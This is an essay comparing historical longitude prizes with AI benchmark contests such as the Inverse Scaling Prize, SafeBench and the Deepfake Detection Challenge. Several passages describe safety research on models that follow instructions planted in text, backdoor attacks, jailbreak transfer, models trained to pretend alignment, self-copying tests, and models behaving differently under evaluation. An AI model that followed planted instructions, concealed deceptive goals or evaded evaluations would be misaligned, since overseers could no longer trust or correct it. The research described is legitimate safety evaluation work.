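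The Panel advised a Longitude Committee, which made the final decision. The Committee's chairman was Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who unlike Maskelyne had no method of his own competing for the prize. Panel members had to stay out of discussions where they had a conflict of interest, but the rules stated only that Committee members' conflicts would be "handled appropriately". A team that disagreed with a decision could complain to the organisers, who would reply within seven working days and explain how to take the complaint further if the team was not satisfied. The rules named no outside body to hear an appeal.

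### A later deadline and a longer time limit

The prize opened on 18 November 2014 and was due to close at the end of 2019 if nobody had won. Nesta extended it, as the rules allowed, and the final deadline was 30 September 2022.

Nesta also copied the progress payments that had supported Harrison. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *The global race to combat antimicrobial resistance* reports that 29 teams received small seed grants in three rounds. The Northlines, a regional newspaper, reports that £2 million went to teams in this way before the final award.

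By April 2022 about 50 teams were still competing, but none had met all the criteria. Nesta then announced that it might relax the 30-minute time limit (Longitude Prize, *60-minute diagnostic tests tackling antibiotic resistance to be eligible*, 2022). If no entry won under that limit, the judges would reconsider the final-round entries under a 60-minute limit.

The eventual winner needs up to 45 minutes, so it could not have won under the original 30-minute limit. The organisers justified the change by saying experts had advised them that a result within an hour would still be very useful to doctors. The Longitude Prize page that gives this reason does not name the experts or explain why 30 minutes had seemed necessary in 2014.

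The change was much fairer than the Board's treatment of Harrison, who faced harder conditions after his watch had passed. Nesta eased a condition, announced this before the last deadline and gave priority to any team that met the old limit. The teams most likely to have lost out were those that had given up on slower designs years earlier, since they had less than six months to return.

### The winner and its accuracy

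The Longitude Prize announced the Committee's choice on 12 June 2024 in *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024). The £8 million went to the PA-100 AST System, a test for urinary tract infections made by Sysmex Astrego in Sweden. More than 250 teams had entered over the decade. Roger Highfield, a member of the Committee, said in *Winner of £8m Longitude Prize will ‘transform fight against superbugs’* that the decision was unanimous.

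The winning team began in a laboratory at Uppsala University and entered in 2015, two years before it had a company, according to the Longitude Prize's *Sysmex Astrego AB*. Its founder, Johan Elf, says the group was developing measurements for basic science until it heard about the prize. His account is some evidence against Howes's view that the large headline reward does little, especially since Highfield says the winner received no seed funding. However, Uppsala University's *Innovation in rapid bacterial diagnostics wins international prize* (2024) reports that the Japanese company Sysmex bought the firm in 2022 and took over development and production, so this was not a lone inventor's victory.

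The user puts less than half a millilitre of urine into a cartridge, where a chip traps any bacteria in about 11,000 tiny channels. Groups of channels contain five antibiotics at various strengths. A microscope photographs the channels about once a minute, and software compares the bacteria's growth with growth in channels without antibiotics. The device reports after 15 minutes whether there is an infection, and 15 to 30 minutes later it reports which antibiotics stop it.

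The award announcement gives these times but no accuracy figures. *Bacteriuria and phenotypic antimicrobial susceptibility testing in 45 min* (Alonso-Tarrés, Benjumea Moreno and colleagues, 2024), the first clinical evaluation, appeared nine days before the award. It compared the device with laboratory methods for 278 women at two Barcelona hospitals. Several of the researchers worked for Sysmex.

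The device's sensitivity depends on what counts as an infection. For the five species it is designed to detect, at concentrations above its stated limit, it found 89 of 106 infections, or 84.0%. Among all the samples that a microbiologist judged positive, it found 94 of 143, or 65.7%. Specificity was about 99% in both analyses. If Nesta had required a sensitivity of 80%, the device would have passed on the first count and failed on the second, so a numerical threshold would also have needed a definition of infection.

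The device was better at choosing antibiotics. Alonso-Tarrés and colleagues report 94.6% agreement with the laboratory. Their counts show 359 exact matches out of 390, or 92.1%. The 94.6% figure seems to include ten results that were off by one category.

They also compared what the device would have recommended with what the doctors, who could not see its results, actually did.

| Error | Doctors | Device |
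|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a patient without an infection | 68 of 135 | 1 of 135 |
| No antibiotic for a patient with an infection | 22 of 143 | 49 of 143 |
| Antibiotic that the bacteria resisted | 26 of 143 | 3 of 143 |

The researchers calculated that the device recommended the best treatment for 78.4% of patients, compared with 58.3% for the doctors. But they counted an untreated infection as no worse than a needless prescription. Doctors who followed the device would have left more than twice as many infections untreated, and the researchers concede that the device cannot reliably rule out infection.

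The Longitude Prize rules required a test to be accurate enough to "eliminate harmful treatment decisions", and the PA-100 did not meet a literal reading of that standard in Barcelona. However, a test could qualify by either ruling out unnecessary antibiotics or identifying an effective one, and the PA-100 does the second well. The Committee may also have seen better results from the independent tests. The rules did not require Nesta to publish those results, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to check.

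### The device since the award

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, had assessed quick urine tests in 2023. Papers prepared for its committee called the PA-100 promising, but NICE's reviewers found the data "very limited". NICE asked for more clinical evidence before it would reconsider the device.

The University of Oxford was already collecting such evidence in TOUCAN, a publicly funded study. Its protocol, *plaTform fOr Urinary tract infection diagnostiC evAluatioN (TOUCAN)*, includes the PA-100 and a rival test. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of new rapid tests for diagnosing urinary tract infections* gives the study's dates as April 2023 to March 2026, so the Committee made its award about halfway through.

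The organisers were open about this. The Longitude Prize's *Implementing rapid diagnostic tests for UTI in the UK healthcare system* (2024) explains that NICE would decide once more data were available. Under the rules, a winner needed only a finished prototype ready for clinical performance trials. Under an equivalent rule, Harrison would have received the full reward after a good test on land, before the voyage.

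There is little later evidence from ordinary practice. Murphy, Outteridge and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a rapid point-of-care urine analyser Sysmex PA-100*, tested the device on 22 samples at a London clinic and found a sensitivity of 64%. That is close to the lower Barcelona figure, though 22 samples are far too few for a precise estimate. The researchers concluded that laboratory culture was still necessary, but that positive results could help doctors avoid antibiotics that would not work.

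Researchers in Spain planned a study of the device's effect on real prescriptions, *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription* (2026), with 87 patients in each group. If about two thirds of patients receive antibiotics, as in Barcelona, the difference in prescription rates between the groups would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

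*Point of care antimicrobial susceptibility testing*, a 2026 review, describes the device as the only approved one on sale that tests antibiotics directly on a patient's bacteria at the point of care.

### The terms of 1714 and 2014

Parliament offered rewards in three tiers, while Nesta offered a single sum to one winner. NICE had found four urine tests promising, and three of them, including the PA-100, were entries for the prize. The teams behind the other two received none of the £8 million. Tiered rewards could have given them some money, but would have required a common scale of performance, which the rules did not provide.

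In both cases, the payer and the judge were only partly separate. Nesta helped fund the prize, ran it, nominated the Panel and controlled the testing, although the Committee had the final say. Nesta's interest probably differed from the one Harrison suspected in the Commissioners. Its business included running prizes for others, and a famous prize with no winner after ten years would have reflected poorly on that business. Nesta therefore had a reason to be lenient, which is as much a problem for the public as undue strictness is for a claimant.

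The 1714 Act was stricter about independent testing than Nesta was, because a claimant could not collect the full reward without a voyage. Nesta could waive its tests, but it planned more of them and did not rely on a single instrument, whereas the Commissioners had relied on H4.

The new prize took nine and a half years from opening to award, including more than 20 months after the final deadline. Harrison waited over 11 years from his watch's arrival in Jamaica to Parliament's last grant. Unlike the Board, Nesta did not hold back half the sum, but it generally required the winner to spend the money on developing and selling the test. The winner kept its patents, but Nesta or Innovate UK will receive a licence to develop and use the winner's rights if the winner fails to do so within five years of the award.

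## AI contests decided by judges: SafeBench, the Inverse Scaling Prize and similar schemes

Nesta's testers could check a quick urine test against a laboratory culture. Entries in a contest for better AI tests can seldom be checked against a similar standard, so several funders have asked a panel to choose the winners. The four schemes in this table all mixed measurement with opinion, in very different proportions.

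| Scheme | Who paid | Who decided | Measured | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | The organisers, advised by reviewers | Whether larger models did worse | Importance, novelty, coverage |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation | Four judges | No fixed measurement | Nearly everything |
| UK AISI's bounty, 2024–25 | UK AISI | Its own staff | Hours of development work | Whether the test was good enough to use |
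| Google DeepMind and Kaggle, 2026 | Google | Judges not named at the launch | AI models' scores on each entry | Whether the scores reflected the ability in question |

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually improve at a task as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people who found tasks on which models get worse instead, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran the contest because such failures could have serious consequences, and developers can't expect the next model to fix them.

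In one winning task, Memo Trap, a model must end a well-known saying with an unexpected word, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The smallest models did this more often than chance would predict. Larger models had memorized the saying better and tended to give its usual ending.

The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, or $250,000 in all. Reviewers with relevant experience scored the entries, and the organisers then decided the awards. This table condenses their rubric.

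| Criterion | Accepted task | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Performance falls with size, with small exceptions | Performance falls at every step |
| Generality | On some public and some private models | On every model tested |
| Importance | A fairly convincing case that the failure could harm someone or shows where models fail | A very convincing case, with large implications for research or use |
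| Novelty | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and instructive about models |
| Coverage | Several kinds and wordings of the task | Almost all the important ones |
| Reproducibility | A weaker trend appears when someone rebuilds the task from its description | The trend is at least about as strong |

The organisers could measure strength and generality and, with more work, test reproducibility. The other three criteria were matters of opinion. The rubric has no separate column for a second prize.

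Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize had to submit at least 300 examples, an argument for the task's importance and a plot of results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Because entrants could have picked examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong, the organisers verified performance with a test the entrants did not control, running the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. After the first round, the organisers returned the private results and the reviewers' comments, and let people enter improved versions in the second round. This helped entrants much as a progress payment helps an inventor, but it weakened the test by revealing something about models that were supposed to be hidden.

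The organisers checked the reference answers too. An entrant could have faked inverse scaling by marking correct answers as wrong, since better models would then have scored worse. Paid workers answered a random sample of at least 50 examples from each winning task and agreed with the entrant's answers 98% to 100% of the time. This rules out large-scale cheating but not a few mistakes. If 6% of a task's answers were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors nearly 5% of the time.

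#### Why the larger prizes went unpaid

The organisers received 99 entries over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes. At the advertised amounts, these prizes came to $55,000, or 22% of the prize pool.

McKenzie and colleagues explain that no entry met the criteria for the larger prizes. Many winning tasks did not sufficiently show that failure would matter in the real world. Similarly, half of the 1714 reward was due for protecting ships near the shore, so a good measurement alone was not enough to earn that half.

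Modus Tollens, another winning task, shows why the organisers might not want to rely on measurement alone. It tests models on arguments such as this: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; therefore he has no pet. Larger models wrongly rejected the conclusion, and McKenzie and colleagues report strong inverse scaling on every model they tested for the contest. The entry looks close to the grand-prize standard on the first two criteria. But the right answer was "Yes" in every example, so a model that tended to answer "No" to questions in this form would score close to zero regardless of its logical ability. McKenzie and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why most models scored near either 0% or 100%. A contest that paid purely for the steepness of the trend could have given $100,000 to a task with this flaw.

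The judging also had a weakness. McKenzie and colleagues list one winner as working at FAR AI, a research organisation that employed some of the organisers and handled the prize money. He may have joined later, and his task showed inverse scaling on GPT-3 and two private model series, which met the rubric's standard for generality. Those results justify the award better than any assurance that the judges were impartial would.

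#### Trends that reversed

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved.

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In one winning entry, a model has to say what a beagle is *not*. The distractor is to recall that a beagle is a dog, and the true task also requires noticing the word "not".

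A simple calculation shows how this can make accuracy fall and then recover. Suppose every question has two options. A model does the true task on a share *t* of the questions and gets them right, does the distractor on a share *d* and gets them wrong, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is *t* + (1 − *t* − *d*)/2, which equals ½ + (*t* − *d*)/2. A small model that only guesses scores 50%. With invented numbers, a medium-sized model with *t* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.6 scores 25%, and a large one with *t* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 scores 85%. Someone who tested only the small and medium-sized models would see clear inverse scaling and could not tell from the scores that the large one would do so well.

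McKenzie and colleagues accept that the reversals happened but question how much some of them mean. On three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues call U-shaped, the larger PaLM models recovered somewhat but still did worse than the small ones. The disagreement resembles the one over H4 at Greenwich, where both sides used the same readings but disagreed about how to score them. Wei and colleagues also caution that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a task is solved, since on some tasks even the best model did little better than chance.

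Other evidence was mixed too. Adding one solved example to each question made the four remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped. OpenAI's GPT-4 did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens but worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. In the Prompt Injection task, models had to ignore instructions planted in a text. Performance improved with model size up to a point and then fell, probably because larger models were better at following instructions, including the planted ones.

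Each winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize showed that performance fell with size among the models tested, all of which are now old, and implied that still larger models would do even worse. The observation is still true, but the forecast failed for most of the tasks. I think the organisers were right to pay for the observation, and a later reversal would be a poor reason to ask for the money back. But people concerned about safety mostly want to know about the next model, so a verified result needs a date and a list of the models tested, much as William Harrison's declaration of H4's rate covered only certain temperatures.

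The organisers made the correction possible by publishing the tasks. They also shared their second-round data with Wei and colleagues and commented on drafts. Kim was an author of both papers.

### SafeBench

SafeBench paid out all of its $250,000 in prize money. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, opened the contest in March 2024 for new benchmarks in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly a hundred entries and eight winners.

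| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill | 40 tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents can resist instructions planted in their data | 97 tasks, over 600 security cases |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden weaknesses in a model | Many experiments on several types of model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Skill at exploiting real flaws in web applications | 40 flaws |
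| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat text safeguards also work on models that accept images | 20,000 text prompts, 8,000 image inputs |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods of detecting models that only pretend to be aligned | 324 pairs of models |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation | Over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Skill at finding errors in biology lab procedures | Not given |

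The two contests spent such different shares of their money partly because they judged entries differently. The Inverse Scaling organisers compared each entry with a standard, and most of the money depended on meeting it. CAIS announced in advance three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, so its judges mainly had to rank the entries. Ranking assures researchers that somebody will be paid, which should help with the mistrust that Khan saw in prizes. But winning first prize in a ranking shows only that the judges preferred an entry to its rivals.

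#### The judges and their criteria

Two of the four judges had ties to the organisations behind the contest. Dan Hendrycks directs CAIS, and Mark Greaves came from AI2050, a programme of Schmidt Sciences. The others were Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Bo Li of the University of Chicago. These ties are less worrying than the Commissioners' position, because CAIS and Schmidt Sciences had already committed to a fixed set of prizes and had little to gain from strict judging. The judges could still have favoured the kinds of safety research that their organisations supported.

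CAIS's newsletter lists three criteria: how clearly a benchmark assesses safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily people can evaluate the results. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of contests, adds that a benchmark should make fine distinctions, be suitably difficult and come with code. None of these criteria includes a number.

The criterion about progress is hard to apply to several of the winners. Progress on AgentDojo means that AI agents are safer to use, but a model that scores higher on Cybench is better at hacking, and BioLP-bench and CVE-Bench also measure skills that could be dangerous. Such tests are useful as warnings, but raising models' scores on them is not a safety goal. CAIS had also told entrants that a benchmark must clearly separate safety from general capability. The judges presumably counted better knowledge of a danger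 as a safety benefit, which is reasonable, though another panel could have excluded half the winners under the same rules.

According to the announcement, the three first-prize entries won for their relevance to current models and problems and their "use of large datasets". The last reason fits Cybench badly, because it has 40 tasks, while the Situational Awareness Dataset, which received a second prize, has over 13,000 questions. Forty difficult hacking tasks may well be worth more than thousands of short questions, but in that case dataset size doesn't explain the decision. The announcement gives no scores that would help a losing entrant understand it.

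The Center for AI Safety's contests also leave little room for complaint. The terms of Humanity's Last Exam, a contest for difficult exam questions that it ran with the company Scale AI, state that "All decisions of judges are final", whatever the legal force of that rule. The same terms barred employees of Scale AI and of the organisers from winning. If SafeBench had a similar rule on finality, an unhappy entrant had nobody to appeal to. Even without one, a researcher who thought a benchmark deserved first prize would have had little basis for an appeal beyond their own opinion, whereas Harrison could point to an error of 38 seconds, within the limit of two minutes.

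It is also unclear how much work the prizes prompted. Entrants could submit a paper they had already published, provided the benchmark came out after the contest opened. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, says it released the benchmark the year before the award and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers build benchmarks as part of their ordinary work, so some of the winning benchmarks would probably have existed without SafeBench. The prize may still have encouraged researchers to document their benchmarks better or to work on safety.

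#### What Cybench measures, and how it has aged

Cybench came from a team at Stanford University that included a law student, Zhang, and several computer science students, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Its tasks are professional-level "capture the flag" exercises in six categories, including web security and cryptography. In each task, a system has to break into a program or solve a security puzzle to retrieve a hidden string of text.

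Each task has a definite answer, but with only 40 tasks the score is imprecise. If the tasks are a fair sample of similar exercises, the score of a model that would solve half of all such exercises has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a lead of four tasks over another model could easily be luck.

Tests like this also become outdated quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' average success on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. UK AISI used its own tasks rather than Cybench's, but they measure a related skill. Models have improved a great deal since, so Cybench's fixed set of 40 tasks probably no longer separates the best ones. Its tasks are also public, so they may be in newer models' training data.

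While models fail most of the tasks, a developer has some evidence that they cannot yet hack well enough to be dangerous. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the test no longer puts an upper bound on their skill, as METR found when it ran its own tasks on Mythos 5.

None of SafeBench's listed criteria required evidence on whether a Cybench score predicts harm, so the judges could reward the benchmark without it. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* warns that researchers often treat a convenient score as if it were the real-world outcome. Halving a model's score for toxic language, for example, need not halve the harm it does. Similarly, Cybench measures whether a model can retrieve a string, which may not predict whether it can break into a defended company and cause damage there. A useful check would compare several models' Cybench scores with how far the same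 models get in realistic networks, and then with what attackers achieve using them.

The best evidence in Cybench's favour is that, by the time of the award, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes had all used it to evaluate leading models. Their choice carries some weight because, like the naval officers who bought chronometers, they had their own reasons to want a good instrument. They may also have chosen it for convenience, since using a public test with ready-made code takes less work than building a new one.

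AgentDojo, another SafeBench winner, gives an AI agent ordinary work to do with data that may contain an attacker's instructions, and measures both whether the agent is useful and whether it stays secure. Both measurements are necessary because an agent that refused to do anything would be perfectly secure. AgentDojo tests the same weakness as the Prompt Injection task, which won only a $5,000 third prize in the earlier Inverse Scaling Prize. The larger award doesn't show that the earlier judges were wrong, because the two entries differ greatly in realism. But the problem has also become more pressing now that agents read email and web pages, and a panel's opinion of importance can go out of date just as a measured trend can.

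Poser has the clearest reference answers on the list because its makers trained one model in each of the 324 pairs to be consistently aligned and the other to be deceptive. Researchers can therefore measure how often a new detection method is right. Guessing would identify the deceptive model in about 162 pairs. It is still unclear whether a model trained to deceive looks the same inside as one that became deceptive by accident.

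### The UK AI Security Institute's bounty

In late 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered to pay outsiders for tests that it would use itself. It wanted tests of what AI systems can do on their own, such as whether one could copy itself across the internet. It also wanted software that helps a model use tools, so that its testers would not underestimate the model's abilities.

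The bounty had two stages. Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the institute's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing costs, built the test with feedback from the institute, and were paid in full if the test met the institute's criteria. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or between £3,000 (30 hours at the lower rate) and £15,000 (75 hours at the higher rate) for a successful task.

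This was closer to the Board's agreement with Kendall than to the rewards in the 1714 Act. The institute was paying for work on an instrument it had helped specify, and applicants did not have to finance the whole project in the hope of winning. But they had to reveal their designs before earning anything, a risk that had made Zachariah Williams so secretive.

The institute paid for, judged and used the tests, so it had a good reason not to buy bad ones, whereas a prize panel can reward a benchmark that its members will never run. But the institute's staff could reject a finished test on a matter of opinion. The £2,000 limited applicants' losses from such rejections but did not cover their time.

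After receiving more interest than it expected, the institute moved the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025. Later that year the institute sought a contractor for similar work through a Find Tender notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Stotles, a site that tracks public contracts, has a listing of the same title that gives the value as £5 million and the supplier as Rethink Priorities UK. That sum would have paid for more than 300 tasks at the bounty's usual maximum, although the contract also covers research. The contract may have been unrelated to how the bounty went, but it suggests that the institute saw ordinary procurement as a good way to get many tests.

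### Google DeepMind and Kaggle

In March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts data-science contests, offered $200,000 for benchmarks of mental abilities. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, named five abilities that most lacked good tests: learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. The two best entries for each ability would receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to submit, and Google promised results on 1 June.

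The judges faced the same problem as SafeBench's, although these were not mainly safety tests. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account of a benchmark in which models draw up staff rotas, illustrates the problem. A conventional program calculates the best possible rota, so the reference answer is beyond dispute, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. Anyone can check those numbers, but the judges had to decide whether drawing up rotas is a good measure of executive functions in general, which no calculation can settle.

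Turn Bench was a winner of the executive-functions prize. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two makers, describes simple games in which the rules or the goal change halfway through. One model realised that it should never have started building a farm, but then decided it had to finish it. The author thinks a good evaluation should either closely match real use or give stable results when the wording and setting change, and concedes that "Turn Bench achieves neither".

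The same author worries that models may not be using their full ability, and suggests thinking of a score as ability multiplied by how much of it the test brings out. In an invented example, a model with an ability of 90 that shows 70% of it scores 63, the same as a model with an ability of 70 that shows 90%, though the difference between them would matter greatly for a safety test.

Burnell and Kelly's own framework called for comparing models with a representative sample of adults. Turn Bench's author tried the games on five people, who found them easy. This shows that the games are not impossibly confusing, but not how well people in general would do. The deadline probably contributed to the small sample, since few teams could recruit a representative one in a month.

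nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that readers of the forum Hacker News complained about the results because they thought an AI system had plainly written one of the grand-prize entries. The article is weak evidence, since it is an opinion piece on a site about no-code software and uses the story to promote certain products. Even if the readers were right, the benchmark could still be good. The complaint would be more serious if the judges had relied on a polished description without checking that the benchmark worked. The judges in the Admiralty's chronometer contest measured the instruments well, though they did not know who had made them, whereas judges of AI benchmarks can read a long description of an entry without learning whether it measures what its makers say it does.

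Google has since introduced a narrower test, a benchmark of 544 prompts that measures how reliably models answer simple, everyday questions (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). An accompanying three-week contest offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Judges can check that models fail a task by running them several times, provided the questions have clear answers. As with the Inverse Scaling Prize, the result will hold only for the models they run, and newer models may soon get the same questions right.

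## AI contests decided by hidden answers

Some contest organisers rank entrants by score. Entrants submit a method, usually as code, and the organisers run it on a hidden test set, which entrants cannot see before scoring. The organisers already have the correct answers and use a published formula to compare the method's output with them. A losing entrant can't blame the result on a panel's taste, as one could in SafeBench.

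Organisers have to hide the items because entrants adapt to whatever they can see. Suppose someone submits 100 detectors of faked video that only guess, and a public leaderboard scores them all on the same 400 videos. The best will typically get about 56% right and appear to have some skill, but on 400 new videos it would get about 50%. The Commissioners had the same worry about a speculator with 144 ordinary watches. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats leakage, in which test material reaches a system before the test, as the most important and difficult problem in evaluating generative AI. It argues that competitions have the best defences against it, because their organisers developed those defences to stop cheating.

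Entries in such a contest can themselves be tests. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* describes a contest in which TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, asked entrants to design science questions that show whether a language model is improving early in its training. TII supplied six models, with copies saved at several stages, and looked for questions on which scores rose steadily. A steady rise shows that the questions measure something that grows with training, though not necessarily scientific knowledge.

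The organisers still choose the test items, decide who may enter and check that the winner followed the rules. ARC Prize offers $2 million in 2026 for AI systems that solve reasoning puzzles and for papers about them. It runs the systems on private puzzles without internet access, and entrants must publish their code before they receive official private scores. But the organisers award prizes at their "sole discretion" and may give more or fewer "based on the spirit of the prize", so even the highest score does not guarantee payment.

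### Stanford's contest to predict test results

Running every AI system on every benchmark is expensive, so in 2026 a Stanford University group called AI Measurement Science (AIMS) held a contest to see how many of the results people could predict instead. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a task in which an entrant's code receives a benchmark question and a description of an AI system, including its developer, release date and settings. The code must return the probability that the system answered correctly, without running the system. The organisers then compare the prediction with a recorded answer that they have never released.

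Entrants can train their code on the public part of AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million responses from 781 AI systems on 270 benchmarks. They may also include a function that selects some answers to see before predicting others.

The Rasch model, one of the methods in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), is a simple way to make such predictions. It assigns each system an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and calculates the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). A system with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 1. The Stanford task is harder because the questions are new and nobody has results from which to calculate their difficulty. The code has to estimate it largely from the text.

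#### How the scoring works

AIMS uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and code that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. If a system's true chance of success is *q* and an entrant predicts *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the same for everyone, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so an entrant gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. If *q* is 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, and a prediction of 1 scores 0.20.

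Entrants in a contest may care more about finishing first than about their expected score. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a contest can then reward dishonest predictions. In its simplest example, many experts predict a single number that is likely to land far from all their honest predictions. An expert who predicts just above or just below the rest of the group can win nearly half the time, despite a worse expected score. Weaker entrants can also win by luck when outcomes are noisy, as they are in the Stanford contest, where a system can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

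Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' predictions, weighted by how well they matched the outcomes. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted who would do well on new questions better than the usual method did. The approach resembles checking a watch against an average of the best other watches, which helps when their errors are independent. If most entrants make the same mistake, though, one who avoids it could lose marks.

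The Stanford contest scores each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded responses. This makes it harder to learn the hidden items by submitting repeatedly, but it adds luck if rivals are scored on different draws. Suppose every answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and one entrant always predicts 80% while another always predicts 70%. The worse entrant would win about 14% of the time on separate draws of 1,000 responses, but almost never if both were scored on the same draw. AIMS planned a final scoring pass after the deadline, and using the same responses for everyone at that stage would remove most of this luck.

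Better predictions could also help with safety testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied a related statistical model to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One use was finding departures from the expected pattern of answers, which may reveal that a language model behaves differently during evaluations. This method might miss a language model that recognised every test and behaved equally well in all of them.

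#### Why the closing date moved

The contest had at least three closing dates. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), it opened in April, with a deadline in August and winners in September. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives a deadline of 20 November. Under the rules, submissions open on 1 September and close on 30 November.

The main change probably happened because the contest moved from one conference to another. AIMS's *AI Measurement Science* announces a workshop on 9 October alongside COLM, a conference on language models, with entrants' papers due on 15 August, which fits the first timetable. In July, NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, listed the contest among 16 accepted for its own competition track. NeurIPS had scheduled that track for 11 and 12 December, which fits the later deadlines. AIMS's announcements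 don't give a reason, so this is an inference from the dates. It doesn't explain the difference between 20 and 30 November, which may be a short extension.

NeurIPS had advised organisers to finish by the end of October "at the absolute latest", but under its tight new timetable AIMS closed a month later. It planned to freeze the ranking on 1 December and then check the top entries by hand for rule-breaking. It had apparently published no final results by 5 December.

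The delay probably did little financial harm, since the rewards listed in the rules are a chance to present at the conference and authorship of a joint paper. If there had been a large cash prize, a team that had finished in August would have had more reason to object to rivals getting three more months. The top ten teams have to release their code to appear in the final ranking.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

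Facebook, now Meta, ran a much richer contest in 2019 and 2020 for software that could detect deepfakes, which are videos altered with AI, often to replace a person's face. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports $1 million in prizes and 2,114 participants, who submitted 35,109 models. The top prize was $500,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*.

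Entrants trained their detectors on 115,000 videos that Facebook had made for the contest with paid actors. Kaggle hosted the contest and showed the entrants' results on a public leaderboard. After entries closed on 31 March 2020, Facebook ran the detectors on 10,000 hidden videos. These included real and faked clips from the internet, as well as new videos that Facebook had disguised in ways it had not used on the public test set.

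The order changed a great deal. This table uses Meta AI's figures for the five winners.

| Team | Place on public data | Place on hidden data | Log loss on hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4th | 1st | 0.42798 |
| \WM/ | 37th | 2nd | 0.42842 |
| NtechLab | 6th | 3rd | 0.43452 |
| Eighteen years old | 10th | 4th | 0.43476 |
| The Medics | 17th | 5th | 0.43711 |

Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector assigned to the correct label. A perfect detector scores zero, and one that always assigns 50% scores 0.693. Seferbekov beat the second team by only 0.00044, so they might well have swapped places on another 10,000 videos.

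Meta AI reports that the winning model, Seferbekov's, was 65.18% accurate on the hidden videos. The 82.56% it reports for public data was the accuracy of a different model, the best on the public leaderboard. Facebook's technology chief did not make this distinction when he told reporters that "the winning models were 82% accuracy", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*. Because the two figures come from different models, the winner's accuracy may have fallen by somewhat less than the 17 points between them.

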